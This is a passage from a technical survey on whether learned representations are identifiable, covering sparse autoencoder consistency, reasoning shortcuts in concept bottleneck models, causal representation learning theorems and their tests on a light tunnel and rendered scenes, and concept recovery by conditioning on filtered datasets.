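Together, these unstable units covered much the same subspace in every run, although the individual vectors differed. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that each SAE learns its own set of axes within a shared region, which is another case of the rotation problem. In terms of the grades above, the data would determine the block but not the concepts inside it. The overlap is weaker evidence for a shared region than it sounds, because the region's effective dimension was about 60% of the whole space's, and two subspaces of that size would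 overlap a good deal by chance.

Keeping only units that recur is a practical remedy. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the units of several SAEs, built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear, and trained it briefly. The new dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

### One dictionary, two readings

Even if every run produced the same dictionary, the explanation of a given image could still vary. Take the vectors

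d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (1, 1)/√2

and call them "red", "large" and "large and red". The activation (1, 1) equals d₁ + d₂, and it also equals √2·d₃. The second code uses fewer units, so a strict enough limit on sparsity would select it. But (2, 1) equals both 2d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + √2·d₃, which use two units each. One code describes a very red and fairly large ball, and the other describes a red ball that is also "large and red".

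*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The proof constructs a dictionary with two perpendicular vectors and two more between them, so that either pair can produce any point in their plane. For every encoder that uses these vectors, there is another that is equally sparse and reconstructs the activations equally well, but activates different units for some inputs. The theorem does not show that trained SAEs have dictionaries as bad as this one.

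To rule out such dictionaries, they adapt the restricted isometry property, a condition from the theory of sparse signals:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The columns of D are the dictionary vectors, and z is a sparse code. The inequality means that a code and the activation it produces must have nearly the same length. If two codes z and z′ gave the same activation, D(z − z′) would be zero, and for δ below 1 the inequality would force z and z′ to be equal. In the example, the two codes for (1, 1) differ by (1, 1, −√2), which has length 2, but D maps this difference to zero, so the condition fails.

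Checking every combination of units is infeasible, since there are about 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 units from 4,096. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello therefore use an approximate restricted isometry property, which requires the condition only for units that are active for either of two inputs drawn from the data. They prove that if two SAEs satisfy this property, reconstruct well and have sufficiently varied codes, their dictionaries and codes are nearly the same up to order and sign. The remaining difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. When they later checked the proofs with the software Lean, they found that their original assumption about how varied the codes must be was too weak, and they corrected it.

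They make three changes to the TopK SAE:

- **Negative weights.** The SAE keeps the scores that are largest in absolute value, so a single unit can represent both a direction and its opposite.
- **A penalty on overlapping vectors.** For the set S of units that an input activates most strongly, training penalises the average of (λᵢ − 1)², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of D_SᵀD_S. For the three vectors above, the eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 2, and the average is 0.67.
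- **A multistep encoder.** The encoder revises its code five times instead of computing it in one go.

The table shows results as these changes are added one after another. "Vectors" is the average cosine between matched dictionary vectors from two runs. "Codes" is the number of matched units active in both runs, divided by the number active in either. The artificial data have known concepts, Pythia is a small language model, and DINOv2 is an image encoder.

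| SAE | Artificial data: vectors | Codes | Pythia: vectors | Codes | DINOv2: vectors | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| With negative weights | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| With penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| With multistep encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

On artificial data, the full method is almost perfectly consistent, while TopK is at a disadvantage because it cannot represent the negative weights in the data. On both real models, the full method reconstructs best but is less consistent than plain TopK. A score of 0.40 means that about 23 of the 40 units active for an input match between two runs. At 0.63, the best result for Pythia, about 31 match. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions.

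The theorem may also not apply to these SAEs. It requires low reconstruction error, and it limits how far any eigenvalue can be from 1, whereas the penalty controls only the average deviation. On Pythia, the penalty lowered that average from 0.18 to 0.11, but with 80 eigenvalues, several could still be zero.

### Known features and random dictionaries

An SAE could learn features consistently and still get them wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs recover the true features of synthetic activations. They generated the activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

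All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while TopK recovered 43%. They found almost exclusively the most common features, because a rarely active feature adds little to the average error that training minimizes. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but the other three still found almost none.

For real models, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions in which one part stayed random. These are results for one type of SAE on the language model Gemma 2 2B:

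| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one unit | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary vectors kept close to a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Dictionary vectors random and fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random and fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how well the single best unit predicts a concept, such as positive sentiment, where a score of 0.5 is chance. Editing measures whether changing units can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others. In a naming test, a language model used a unit's description to guess which texts activated that unit. The model was right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the version whose vectors were close to their random starting values.

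Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. This seems right for naming and probing. With more than 70,000 units, some will match a given concept by chance. But the strongest "random" baseline is partly learned. Its vectors must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so training can determine up to 36% of their squared length. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across three layers of two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

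There is less evidence on multimodal models. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs for CLIP with completely random ones by looking at the images that activated rare units. Some trained units in two of the four layers had clearer themes, while many in the other two were ambiguous.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

A concept bottleneck model also learns from the correct answers, but many sets of concepts can lead to the same answers. Suppose a model must classify the sum of two handwritten digits as odd or even. It receives no labels for the digits, only the rule that it must add its two concepts and check whether the sum is odd or even. It could learn to identify every digit correctly, but it could also learn to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. For a 7 and a 4, it would then output 1 and 0, whose sum is odd, so its answer would be correct.

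*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies such reasoning shortcuts, in which a model predicts the training answers perfectly from concepts that lack their intended meanings. Unlike leakage, a shortcut needs no extra information in the concept scores, which here contain less information than the true digits.

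The problem gets worse when the model also has to learn the rule. Suppose no training pair has an even digit followed by an odd one. A model that reads even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1 can then subtract the second value from the first and be right on every training pair. For a 4 and a 7 it gets −1, a result that never came up in training. For digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the rule is given and about 100,000 when the model learns it.

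They also prove that shortcuts cannot occur under four conditions. The image must determine the true concepts, and the true concepts must determine the answer. The model's final layer must gain no advantage from spreading probability across different concepts. Finally, no wrong combination of definite concepts and a definite rule may fit all the training answers. Under these conditions, every model that fits the training data perfectly has the right concepts and rule, except that the concepts may be reordered or relabelled.

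Predicting the sum instead of its parity meets the last condition. If the model maps digit a to f(a) and must add the results, a pair of identical digits requires f(a) + f(a) = 2a, so f(a) = a. In the experiments, an ordinary concept bottleneck model without concept labels recovered the digits with an F1 score of 0.99 on this task. On the parity task, its answers scored 0.90 but its digits scored 0.09. Even a model given the correct rule reached only 0.43 for the digits.

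Labels for the concepts helped. In theory, training on several tasks that share the same concepts would also help, because a shortcut would have to work for all of them. Training the model to reconstruct the image, or to use all its concepts equally often, brought no benefit. Training it to treat altered copies of an image alike stopped it from merging digits, but did not make it give each digit the right meaning.

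Bortolotti and colleagues also tested models on the kinds of digit pairs missing from training. With no extra labels, the F1 score for the answers was 0.01. Labels for all the digits raised it to 0.40, and adding direct training on the rule raised it to 0.97. When they gave the learned rule the true digits of these pairs, it scored only 0.69 on average, and its score varied widely between runs.

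## Causal representation learning and its tests against known causes

Repainting the ball changed its redness but not its size, which gave a reason to prefer redness and size over mixtures of the two. Causal representation learning (CRL) generalises this idea. Researchers have proved theorems about what extra data would determine the hidden causes of an image, and several groups have tested CRL methods on systems whose causes they set themselves.

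### Causes, a graph and a mixing function

CRL assumes that a few hidden variables z₁, …, zₙ produced each observation x, such as an image. Some of these variables influence others, and a graph of arrows without loops records which ones do. The variables with arrows into zᵢ are its parents. The joint distribution then has one factor per variable:

p(z) = ∏ᵢ p(zᵢ | parents of zᵢ)

Each factor is called a mechanism. An unknown mixing function f turns the variables z into data, x = f(z), and different z always give different x. The aim is to recover both the variables and the graph from x, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the variables.

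Moran and Aragam give two examples from biology. In one, x lists the activity of a cell's genes, and the hidden variables are processes that raise or lower the activity of groups of genes together. In the other, x is a microscope image of a cell that has received a drug. In both cases scientists can intervene, by disabling a gene or giving a drug, but they cannot directly observe the variables that the intervention changes.

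The data can also be a model's activations. The mixing function is then linear if the linear representation hypothesis holds, as in the formula φ = c + r·u + s·v for the ball. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites the hypothesis as a reason to study linear mixing, even though such mixing is too simple for pixels.

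### What repainting the ball rules out

Take redness r and size s again as independent bell curves with variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gave an equally independent pair:

r′ = (r + s)/√2
s′ = (s − r)/√2

Now suppose someone repaints every ball in a random shade, so that redness has variance 4, and leaves the sizes alone. This raises the variance of r and changes nothing else about r and s, but it raises the variances of both r′ and s′ to 2.5 and gives them a correlation of −0.6. Anyone who knows that repainting acted on only one variable can reject r′ and s′. The same argument rules out every rotation except those by multiples of 90 degrees, which only swap r and s or reverse their signs.

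Two separate collections of pictures are enough for this, and they don't need to show the same ball before and after the change. We need to know that the painter changed only one variable, which we cannot confirm from the pictures, but we don't need to know which one.

With a nonlinear mixing function, variances and correlations are not enough, but a classifier trained to distinguish repainted balls from ordinary ones can help. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, which here is 3r²/8 plus a constant. The gradient of this log ratio with respect to (r, s) is (3r/4, 0), while neither entry is zero when the gradient is taken with respect to (r′, s′). A method can therefore look for variables that concentrate the gradient in one entry. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) builds on methods of this kind.

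Causes can also influence one another. Suppose the balls are balloons that turn paler as they stretch, so that size is a parent of redness. Inflating a balloon changes both variables but only one mechanism, because redness still follows from size by the same rule. CRL needs an intervention that changes a single mechanism.

A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its parents, as when someone paints every balloon a random shade regardless of its size. A soft intervention changes how the variable depends on its parents but keeps the dependence, as when someone switches to a rubber that fades less when it stretches. Soft interventions are common in practice. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of RNA interference in genetics.

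However, soft interventions are less informative. If we only ever change the rule by which redness (r) depends on size (s), without removing the dependence, we cannot distinguish redness from a mixture such as r + 2s. The rule linking this mixture to size changes exactly when the rule for redness does, so both descriptions fit the data. A hard intervention distinguishes them because it makes redness independent of size, while r + 2s still depends on size.

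### How many interventions are enough

The table shows how many interventions various theorems require for five causes. All rows except the last also require either data collected without an intervention or an equivalent reference. Chen, Liu and Wang review the work behind the first three rows.

| Interventions | Mixing function | Number for five causes | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|
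| Hard, one variable each | Linear | 5 | Each variable and the graph |
| Soft, one variable each | Linear | 5 | Mixtures of each variable with its ancestors, and which variables are ancestors of which |
| Hard, two per variable | Nonlinear | 10 | Each variable and the graph |
| One variable each, causes linear and Gaussian | Nonlinear | 5 | Each variable and the graph |
| Several variables held constant at once | Linear | 4 | Each variable and the graph |
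| Any sufficiently varied changes | Nonlinear | 26 datasets for a chain | The graph, and each variable mixed at most with certain parents |

The fourth row describes the contrastive method, which researchers later tested on real images. According to *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), the method's theorem applies even when the variable each intervention changed is unknown, but it requires each cause to be a weighted sum of its parents plus Gaussian noise.

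Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) proved the result in the fifth row in *Beyond identifiability*. If each intervention acts on one variable, the number of interventions has to grow in proportion to the number of variables. Fewer can be enough if each intervention acts on several variables at once. Suppose three variables have the directions u, v and w in the data. If we hold the third variable constant, the data vary only in the plane of u and v. If we hold the second constant instead, they vary only in the plane of u and w. The two planes meet in the line along u, which gives the first variable's direction.

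For this to work with every variable, each pair of variables needs one intervention that holds the first constant but not the second, and another that does the reverse. Four interventions are enough for six variables if each variable is held constant in a different two of the four, and ten can be enough for 252. The method uses the dimensions of the overlaps to work out which variables each intervention affected, so this doesn't have to be known in advance. But the theorem assumes a linear mixing function without measurement noise, and noise would make real data vary slightly in every direction. To recover the graph, the method also needs ordinary data at two noise levels.

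Ng and colleagues make the weakest demands on the interventions, which can be hard or soft, can change several mechanisms at once, and can have unknown targets. The price is a larger number of datasets. For n causes, their theorem needs at least

3n + 3e + t − 2k + 1

Here e is the number of pairs of causes that are directly linked or share a child, t is the number of triangles these pairs form, and k is the number of causes without children. For a chain of five causes, the total is 15 + 12 + 0 − 2 + 1 = 26, and if every cause influences all the later ones, the total is 54. The theorem also assumes particular forms of Gaussian noise in the causes. So far, Ng and colleagues have tested it only in simulations with three variables.

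Chen, Liu and Wang allow similar changes with a linear mixing function and need only as many datasets as there are causes, provided that at most one of the noise terms is Gaussian. In both studies, a recovered variable may still contain some of its parents, as redness did in the balloon example.

### A block of causes instead of single ones

Acartürk and colleagues ask what remains possible if researchers cannot isolate single variables. They list six standard assumptions for nonlinear mixing:

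- Each intervention changes one variable.
- It removes the influence of that variable's parents.
- Interventions come in pairs with the same target.
- The two interventions in a pair have sufficiently different effects.
- The samples are independent.
- Researchers know the number of variables.

Their theorem replaces the first four with two conditions on the interventions as a whole. The set of variables that the interventions change must include the parents of every variable in it. The interventions must also be varied enough, which requires at least as many interventions as there are variables in the set. The data then determine this set as a block, separate from everything else.

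Suppose the available changes always affect redness and size together, in varying proportions, and never affect the lighting. The theorem then guarantees that a method can separate redness and size from the lighting, but not from each other. Its weaker assumptions therefore leave open whether the variables are redness and size or p and q.

### Several views, or a record over time

Some CRL methods use several views of the same scene and no interventions. Suppose each picture of a ball comes with a sensor reading that depends on the ball's size alone, in some unknown way. We can train one encoder for pictures and another for readings so that their outputs match within each pair but vary across pairs. The outputs can match only on information that both views contain, so the picture encoder should learn size and drop redness.

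*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) describes the multiview method, which allows almost any smooth distribution of the causes and needs only one environment, but requires each view to be an invertible function of the causes behind it. The method recovers the shared causes as a block, so it can isolate a single cause only if that cause is all that two views share. An image and its caption are also two views of one scene, which is why similar theorems exist for models like CLIP.

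A third group of methods uses time series. CITRIS, for example, assumes that each cause depends only on the values at the previous step, and that researchers know which cause, if any, they intervened on at each step. One long recording replaces separate environments. CITRIS allows for noise in the observations and for causes with several coordinates, and it is designed to give each cause its own group of recovered variables.

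A recording helps less if causes influence one another within a single frame. When a person moves, for example, the position of one joint limits the position of another at the same moment (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*). A mixture of the two positions may predict the next frame as well as the separate positions do, so a method needs a further assumption, for example that few variables influence one another.

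### A light tunnel with five known inputs

Researchers usually test causal representation learning methods on artificial data that they generate to satisfy each method's assumptions. Gamella and colleagues wanted to test them on a real but simple physical system. They used a light tunnel, a closed chamber with red, green and blue LEDs at one end, two polarising filters on rotating frames, a camera and several sensors. A computer sets the five causes that a method has to recover: the brightness of each of the three colours and the angles of the two polarisers.

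The physics is well understood. The light reaching the camera is roughly proportional to the brightness of the LEDs, until the middle of the image is overexposed. The polarisers dim the light by a factor that depends on cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles. They also shift the colours slightly, and reflections from their frames reveal the individual angles. Different inputs therefore give different images, as the theorems require. But the images contain noise, because the LEDs flicker 2,000 times a second and the camera adds errors.

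Gamella and colleagues trained a small supervised network on 5,000 labelled images to check that the images contain the necessary information. The network predicted the five inputs with an R² of 0.98 on the data for the first two methods and 0.91 on the data for CITRIS. They also trained a second small network as a simulator, which produces very similar images from the same inputs without noise. They could then run each method on both real and simulated images.

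To test the contrastive method, the researchers drew the inputs from a linear model with Gaussian noise, as the method assumes. They collected 60,000 images, 10,000 without an intervention and 10,000 for an intervention on each input. On simulated images, the method had an MCC of 0.89, and its estimate of the causal graph contained two errors. On real images, the MCC was 0.29, the graph contained 7.6 errors on average, and five training runs gave very different graphs. None of the 54 combinations of training settings they tried raised the MCC above 0.36.

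An MCC of 0.29 is low even for a bad mixture, since any rotation of five independent, equally variable causes would have an MCC of at least 0.45. The comparison is rough because the tunnel's inputs were not independent, but it suggests that the method lost information about the causes as well as mixing them.

Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise, the main difference between the real and simulated images. The method must detect small differences between datasets, which noise can hide. Its implementation assumes a noiseless mixing function, so the result does not contradict the theorem. But it does show that this seemingly minor assumption can determine whether the method works on images from an ordinary camera.

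For the multiview method, Gamella and colleagues paired the camera images with three other views. One was the current drawn by the LEDs and the readings of the light sensors in front of the second polariser, which depend only on the colours. The other two were the readings of the angle sensors, one for each polariser. The researchers told the method which causes each pair of views shared. It recovered the colours, with R² values of about 0.8 for red, 0.7 for green and 0.9 for blue in one typical setting. For the angles, the values were only about 0.4. Even these overstate how well the image encoder did, because the score averages the encoders for both views, and the encoders for the angle sensors had learned the angles well.

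The theory would suggest the opposite result. The readings that helped to recover the colours violate the assumption of invertibility, since different colours can produce similar readings, whereas each angle sensor simply measures its angle. The same image encoder reached an R² of 0.99 for the angles when the researchers trained it with labels, so the network's design was not the obstacle. They suspect that the angles are hard to find without labels because the images show them only indirectly, while the colours correspond to an image's three colour channels. Results on simulated images were about the same, so noise does not explain the failure.

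To test CITRIS, Gamella and colleagues recorded 100,000 steps of a process whose inputs changed over time. If the method had worked, each group of recovered variables would have predicted its own cause and no other. The average R² for the right cause was 0.09 on real images and 0.12 on simulated ones, while the highest R² for a wrong cause was over 0.6 in both cases. The researchers left out a step of the original procedure that uses the true causes to choose the best model, because nobody would know those causes in a real application. They could not find out why the method failed.

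Gamella and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment tests only assumptions about the mixing function, because they chose the inputs' distribution and causal links themselves. It does not test whether real causes behave as the theorems require. They consider only failure informative, since a method that succeeds in the tunnel might still fail on photographs of streets. They tested one method from each group and favoured methods with available code. For the multiview method and CITRIS, they could not rule out that a different network or more data would have helped.

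An erratum in the published version, which followed discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the multiview method, and his colleagues, clarifies in what sense the tunnel's mixing function is invertible and corrects a statement about R². The causes in the experiment are correlated, so a successful multiview method could still predict causes that the two views do not share. The corrections do not change the main finding, because the low scores for the angles concern causes that the views do share.

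Other researchers have since used the tunnel's recordings in *CIDER-FM* (2026), where a model predicts how the brightness of the red LEDs affects a light sensor. The model receives the colour settings as inputs, so the experiment doesn't test whether a method can discover them.

### Rendered robots and falling balls

Acartürk and colleagues had more success with a simulated robot arm. They rendered images of the arm from two cameras and varied only its six joint angles. In their first experiment, the data satisfied all six standard assumptions. An existing CRL method that recovers single variables estimated the angles with typical errors of 7 to 27 degrees, depending on the joint. These errors were similar to those of a supervised method trained on about 6,500 labelled poses. With labels for the whole dataset, the supervised method's errors fell to between 2 and 6 degrees. The CRL method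 used no labels in training, but the researchers used 1,000 labelled samples afterwards to convert its outputs into angles.

The second experiment tested the block method on videos that violated all six assumptions. The frames were not independent, and moving one joint also moved the others. The researchers reserved some of the encoder's coordinates for the joints and added a penalty that discourages differences between datasets from showing up in the remaining coordinates. With 32 coordinates in total, the reserved ones predicted the joint angles with an R² of 0.61, compared with 0.23 without the penalty. All 32 together reached 0.67 with the penalty and 0.77 without it, so the penalty also lost some information. The penalty concentrates information about the joints in the reserved coordinates, but R² does not measure whether the method can separate one joint from another, and the theorem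 does not guarantee that it can.

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test with more complicated scenes. It contains about 200,000 images and 3 million video frames made with graphics software, though the 3 million comes from the abstract and the main text says 300 million. The 24 scenes include people in rooms, physical experiments, robots and traffic. Each has between 3 and about 100 hidden variables, all of them known. Unlike the light tunnel, the scenes contain no sensor noise, so they test how methods handle visual complexity.

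The researchers first ran four methods on three physical scenes without adapting the scenes to the methods' assumptions. The table shows average scores.

| Method | What it relies on | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | Labels for the causes | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | Differences between environments | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | Telling matching pairs from others | 0.43 | 0.97 |
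| Multiview | Agreement between views | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | Few links between causes | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the four methods have a high R² and a much lower MCC, so they retain the causes but mix them, as p and q do for the ball. For two of these methods, Multiview and Contrastive Learning, a low MCC is expected because their theorems guarantee only that they recover blocks. Sufficient Change should recover single variables, but it needs 2n + 1 environments if n variables differ between them, and the dataset provided only four.

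The results were worse on video. Five methods for time series had MCCs of 0.17 to 0.25 in a scene with falling objects and 0.19 to 0.25 in one with a robot. IDOL, which assumes that few causes influence one another, had the highest MCC in both scenes.

Chen, Deng and colleagues also tested how much the environments matter. Sufficient Change's MCC clearly improved when they generated a new version of one scene with enough environments. When they gave Sufficient Change wrong environment labels, its R² fell to −6.8, much worse than always guessing the average. A wrong assumption can therefore do more harm than a missing one, and someone without access to the true causes might not notice.

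### Combining causal constraints with ordinary training

A method's training objective usually has two parts, which Li and colleagues write as

loss = task loss + λ · causal constraint

The task determines what information the encoder has to keep, for example by requiring it to reconstruct the image. The constraint encourages the structure that a theorem assumes, and λ sets its weight. Theoretical work has concentrated on the constraint, so Li and colleagues kept it fixed and changed the task. They used two scenes from CausalVerse, whose team overlaps with theirs. One scene has images of a ball on a slope, with 7 hidden variables, and the other has videos of a robot, with 57. The image constraint comes from the Sufficient Change method, and the video constraint comes from TDRL, a time-series method.

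| Task | Images: MCC | Images: R² | Video: MCC | Video: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match two views of the same input, or past with future | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Reconstruct a clean image from a corrupted one | 0.57 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Reconstruct the input (the original task) | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Assign the input to a learned cluster | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Predict the features of another view | 0.44 | 0.91 | – | – |
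| Predict the next frame | – | – | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Fill in hidden parts of the input | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Reconstruct an intermediate layer | – | – | 0.08 | 0.69 |

Contrastive training, in the first row, had the highest MCC for both images and video, exceeding reconstruction by 0.14 and 0.11. Filling in hidden parts scored 0.10 and 0.17 below reconstruction. If the causes were independent and equally variable, mixing them all equally would give an MCC of 0.38 for 7 causes and 0.13 for 57. By that rough standard, contrastive training partly separates the causes, but most remain mixed, and the worst tasks do no better than equal mixing.

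The study covers only one scene of each kind, and Li and colleagues have no theory that predicts which task suits which constraint. Every version in the table keeps the causal constraint, so the comparison does not show how much that constraint contributes to the separation. This matters for foundation models because CLIP's training was contrastive but had no causal constraint.

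## Concepts as linear subspaces, recovered by conditioning

Most theorems in causal representation learning require roughly as many interventions as there are hidden causes. That may be feasible for a robot arm with six joints, but nobody knows how many causes lie behind an ordinary photograph or could intervene on them all. In *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) therefore try to recover only a few chosen concepts, such as redness and size, and leave the rest of the image unexplained. They also replace interventions with conditioning, which means filtering the data. Instead of repainting a ball, one can select the pictures in which it looks red.

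### Concepts, atoms and filtered datasets

In the linear definition of a concept, an image is x = f(z), where z is a hidden vector with d coordinates. The image has the concept A at the value b (its "valuation") if Az = b. For an atomic concept, or atom, A is a single row a, and ⟨a, z⟩ is the amount of the concept in the image.

If z has three coordinates, the pictures with redness 2 form a plane, and those with redness 3 form a parallel plane. The pictures with redness 2 and size 1 form the line where the plane for redness 2 crosses the plane for size 1. Mathematicians call these flat sets affine subspaces.

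The formula for pictures that someone has filtered by redness, with some random error of judgement, extends to concepts with several atoms. A picture then has to pass on every atom:

p_C(z) ∝ p(z) · ∏ₖ q((Az − b)ₖ)

As before, p is the distribution of the unfiltered pictures and q is the density of the error, which the theorem assumes is Gaussian with variance σ². A picture differs from the target on atom k by (Az − b)ₖ.

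The theorem assumes that we have the unfiltered collection and several filtered ones. We don't need to know which atoms the collector used for each dataset, what the target values were, or how many atoms exist. The distribution p can be almost anything.

### What the theorem guarantees

If five premises hold, any two models that fit all the datasets give each atom the same values, except for order, scale and shift. The value that a method recovers for an atom is always

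λ(⟨a, z⟩ + c)

where λ is not zero and both λ and c are the same for every picture. For redness r, a method could return −2r + 5, but it could not return a mixture with size such as r + s. Apart from the shift, this is the strictest of the grades of identifiability described earlier.

The theorem does not cover the parts of z that no filter acts on. It also does not determine the angle between two concepts' directions, because stretching the latent space can change that angle without changing either concept's value in any picture.

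For n atoms, the theorem needs at least n + 2 datasets, however large d is. In Rajendran and colleagues' example of five concepts in a latent space with 1,000 dimensions, it needs about 7 datasets, while most earlier theorems would need about 1,000. They also show that an older proof technique from nonlinear ICA would work with 2n + 1 datasets, or 11 in this case.

The smaller number is only possible if some datasets combine filters. The theorem's conditions imply that at least two datasets must filter for each atom, at different values. If every dataset filters for only one atom, five atoms require ten filtered datasets plus the unfiltered one, again 11 in total. With combined filters, six datasets can be enough, for example one for atom 1, one each for the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, and one for atom 5.

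### An example with redness and size

Suppose the two atoms are redness r and size s, and the error has variance 1. We have one unfiltered dataset of pictures and three filtered ones. For each filtered dataset, let L be the log of the ratio of a picture's density in the unfiltered dataset to its density in the filtered one.

| Dataset | Target values | L, apart from a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Redness | r = 2 | ½(r − 2)² |
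| Size | s = 2 | ½(s − 2)² |
| Both | r = 1 and s = 4 | ½(r − 1)² + ½(s − 4)² |

The distribution p cancels out of the last column because it is a factor in both densities. The function f also cancels, because it changes both densities of a picture by the same factor. A classifier can therefore estimate L from pixels, as with the repainted balls, even though L depends only on the atoms in the filter.

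This also works when concepts are correlated in the selected data. If red balls tend to be small, the redness dataset will contain many small balls, but unfiltered balls with the same redness are just as likely to be small, so the effect cancels in the ratio. Similarly, a sample of extraverts who happen to be young could still isolate extraversion if they were selected for extraversion and not age.

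Rajendran and colleagues collect the coefficients of L in two matrices with one row per dataset. M has a 1 wherever a dataset filters for an atom (in general 1/σ²), and B has the target value in the same place:

M = [(1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1)]

B = [(2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 4)]

The squares r² and s² enter L through M, and the linear terms enter through B. If we add the first two datasets and subtract the third, using the weights v = (1, 1, −1), then vᵀM = (0, 0) and the squares cancel. The linear terms remain, because vᵀB = (1, −2):

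L(redness) + L(size) − L(both) = 2s − r − 4.5

Suppose that a ball has r = 3 and s = 4, and that we know only the three values of L. L(redness) is ½, so r must be 3 or 1. L(size) is 2, so s must be 4 or 0. For the four combinations, 2s − r equals 5, −3, 7 and −1. The formula above equals 0.5 for this ball, so 2s − r = 5, and only the true combination fits. For a few balls, two combinations fit, but we can use nearby pictures to tell which is right.

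Now suppose the third dataset had used the same targets as the other two, r = 2 and s = 2. L(both) would then equal L(redness) + L(size) for every picture, so the difference would always be zero. The third dataset would add no information, and we would know only how far each ball is from the two targets, not on which side. The theorem therefore requires vᵀB to have no zero entries, which in this example means that the third dataset's target for each atom must differ from the one used for that atom in the other datasets.

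Rajendran and colleagues write that equal values would prevent identifiability, which looks slightly too strong for the example. A recovered scale that followed true redness above 2 and mirrored it below 2 would have a kink at 2, which the smoothness of f does not allow. If balls of every redness and size occur, the only remaining ambiguity is whether to reverse the whole scale, and the theorem already permits that. So the requirement is needed for their proof, but perhaps not for the result. They expect that n + 1 datasets could be enough under suitable assumptions.

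### How the proof works in general

With more atoms, L is still a sum of squared distances from the targets, with one term for each atom in the filter. Rajendran and colleagues first use this to work out which datasets filter for which atoms. L(redness) is lowest for pictures with exactly the target redness, and everything else about those pictures can vary, so they form a set with d − 1 dimensions. The pictures that minimise L(both) form a set with d − 2 dimensions. The pictures that minimise L(redness) + L(both) also form a set with d − 2 dimensions. A third atom would have reduced this to d − 3, so the redness dataset's atom must be one of the two atoms in the combined dataset. Repeating this for all combinations of datasets determines the number of atoms and, apart from their names, which atoms each dataset filters for.

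The next step recovers the target values. If two datasets share an atom, the proof holds the other atoms fixed and compares where L is lowest for each dataset. This gives the distance between the two targets but not which is higher, so the sign of each atom's scale remains undetermined.

Any two models that fit the data now have the same M and B, once their scales have been standardised. L depends only on the picture, so it has the same value whether we compute it from one model's latent variables or the other's. The proof differentiates this equality and uses weights like v to show that the two models agree on every atom for almost all pictures, and by continuity for the rest.

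We can also check directly that the mixtures p = r + s and q = r − s do not fit the data. In terms of p and q, the log ratio for the redness dataset is (p + q − 4)²/8. Expanding this gives a pq term, which filters with separate errors for p and q cannot produce. If the collector had filtered for p and q instead, the theorem would recover p and q. The theorem recovers whatever the collector was judging, so it recovers redness and size here because the collector used them to select pictures, not because they caused anything.

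### Can real data meet the premises?

The first premise is that f is differentiable and never turns two different vectors into the same image. This fails when a picture hides the concept. For example, a red ball and a blue ball look the same in a dark enough photograph or when hidden behind a wall. Camera noise is also a problem because it lets the same scene produce many images. Noise is probably why a related contrastive method failed on real images of the light tunnel, though it worked on simulated ones.

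The theorem's assumption that concepts are linear in z is weaker than it sounds. Because f can be almost any smooth function, we can often choose z so that redness and size are two of its coordinates. The assumption is more demanding when z must be the embedding of an existing model such as CLIP. Sonthalia and colleagues found that a concept's direction agreed across different kinds of image in only about half of their tests. Some properties, such as hue, cannot be atoms. Hue runs in a circle from red through green and blue back to red, and no single linear score can represent that circle.

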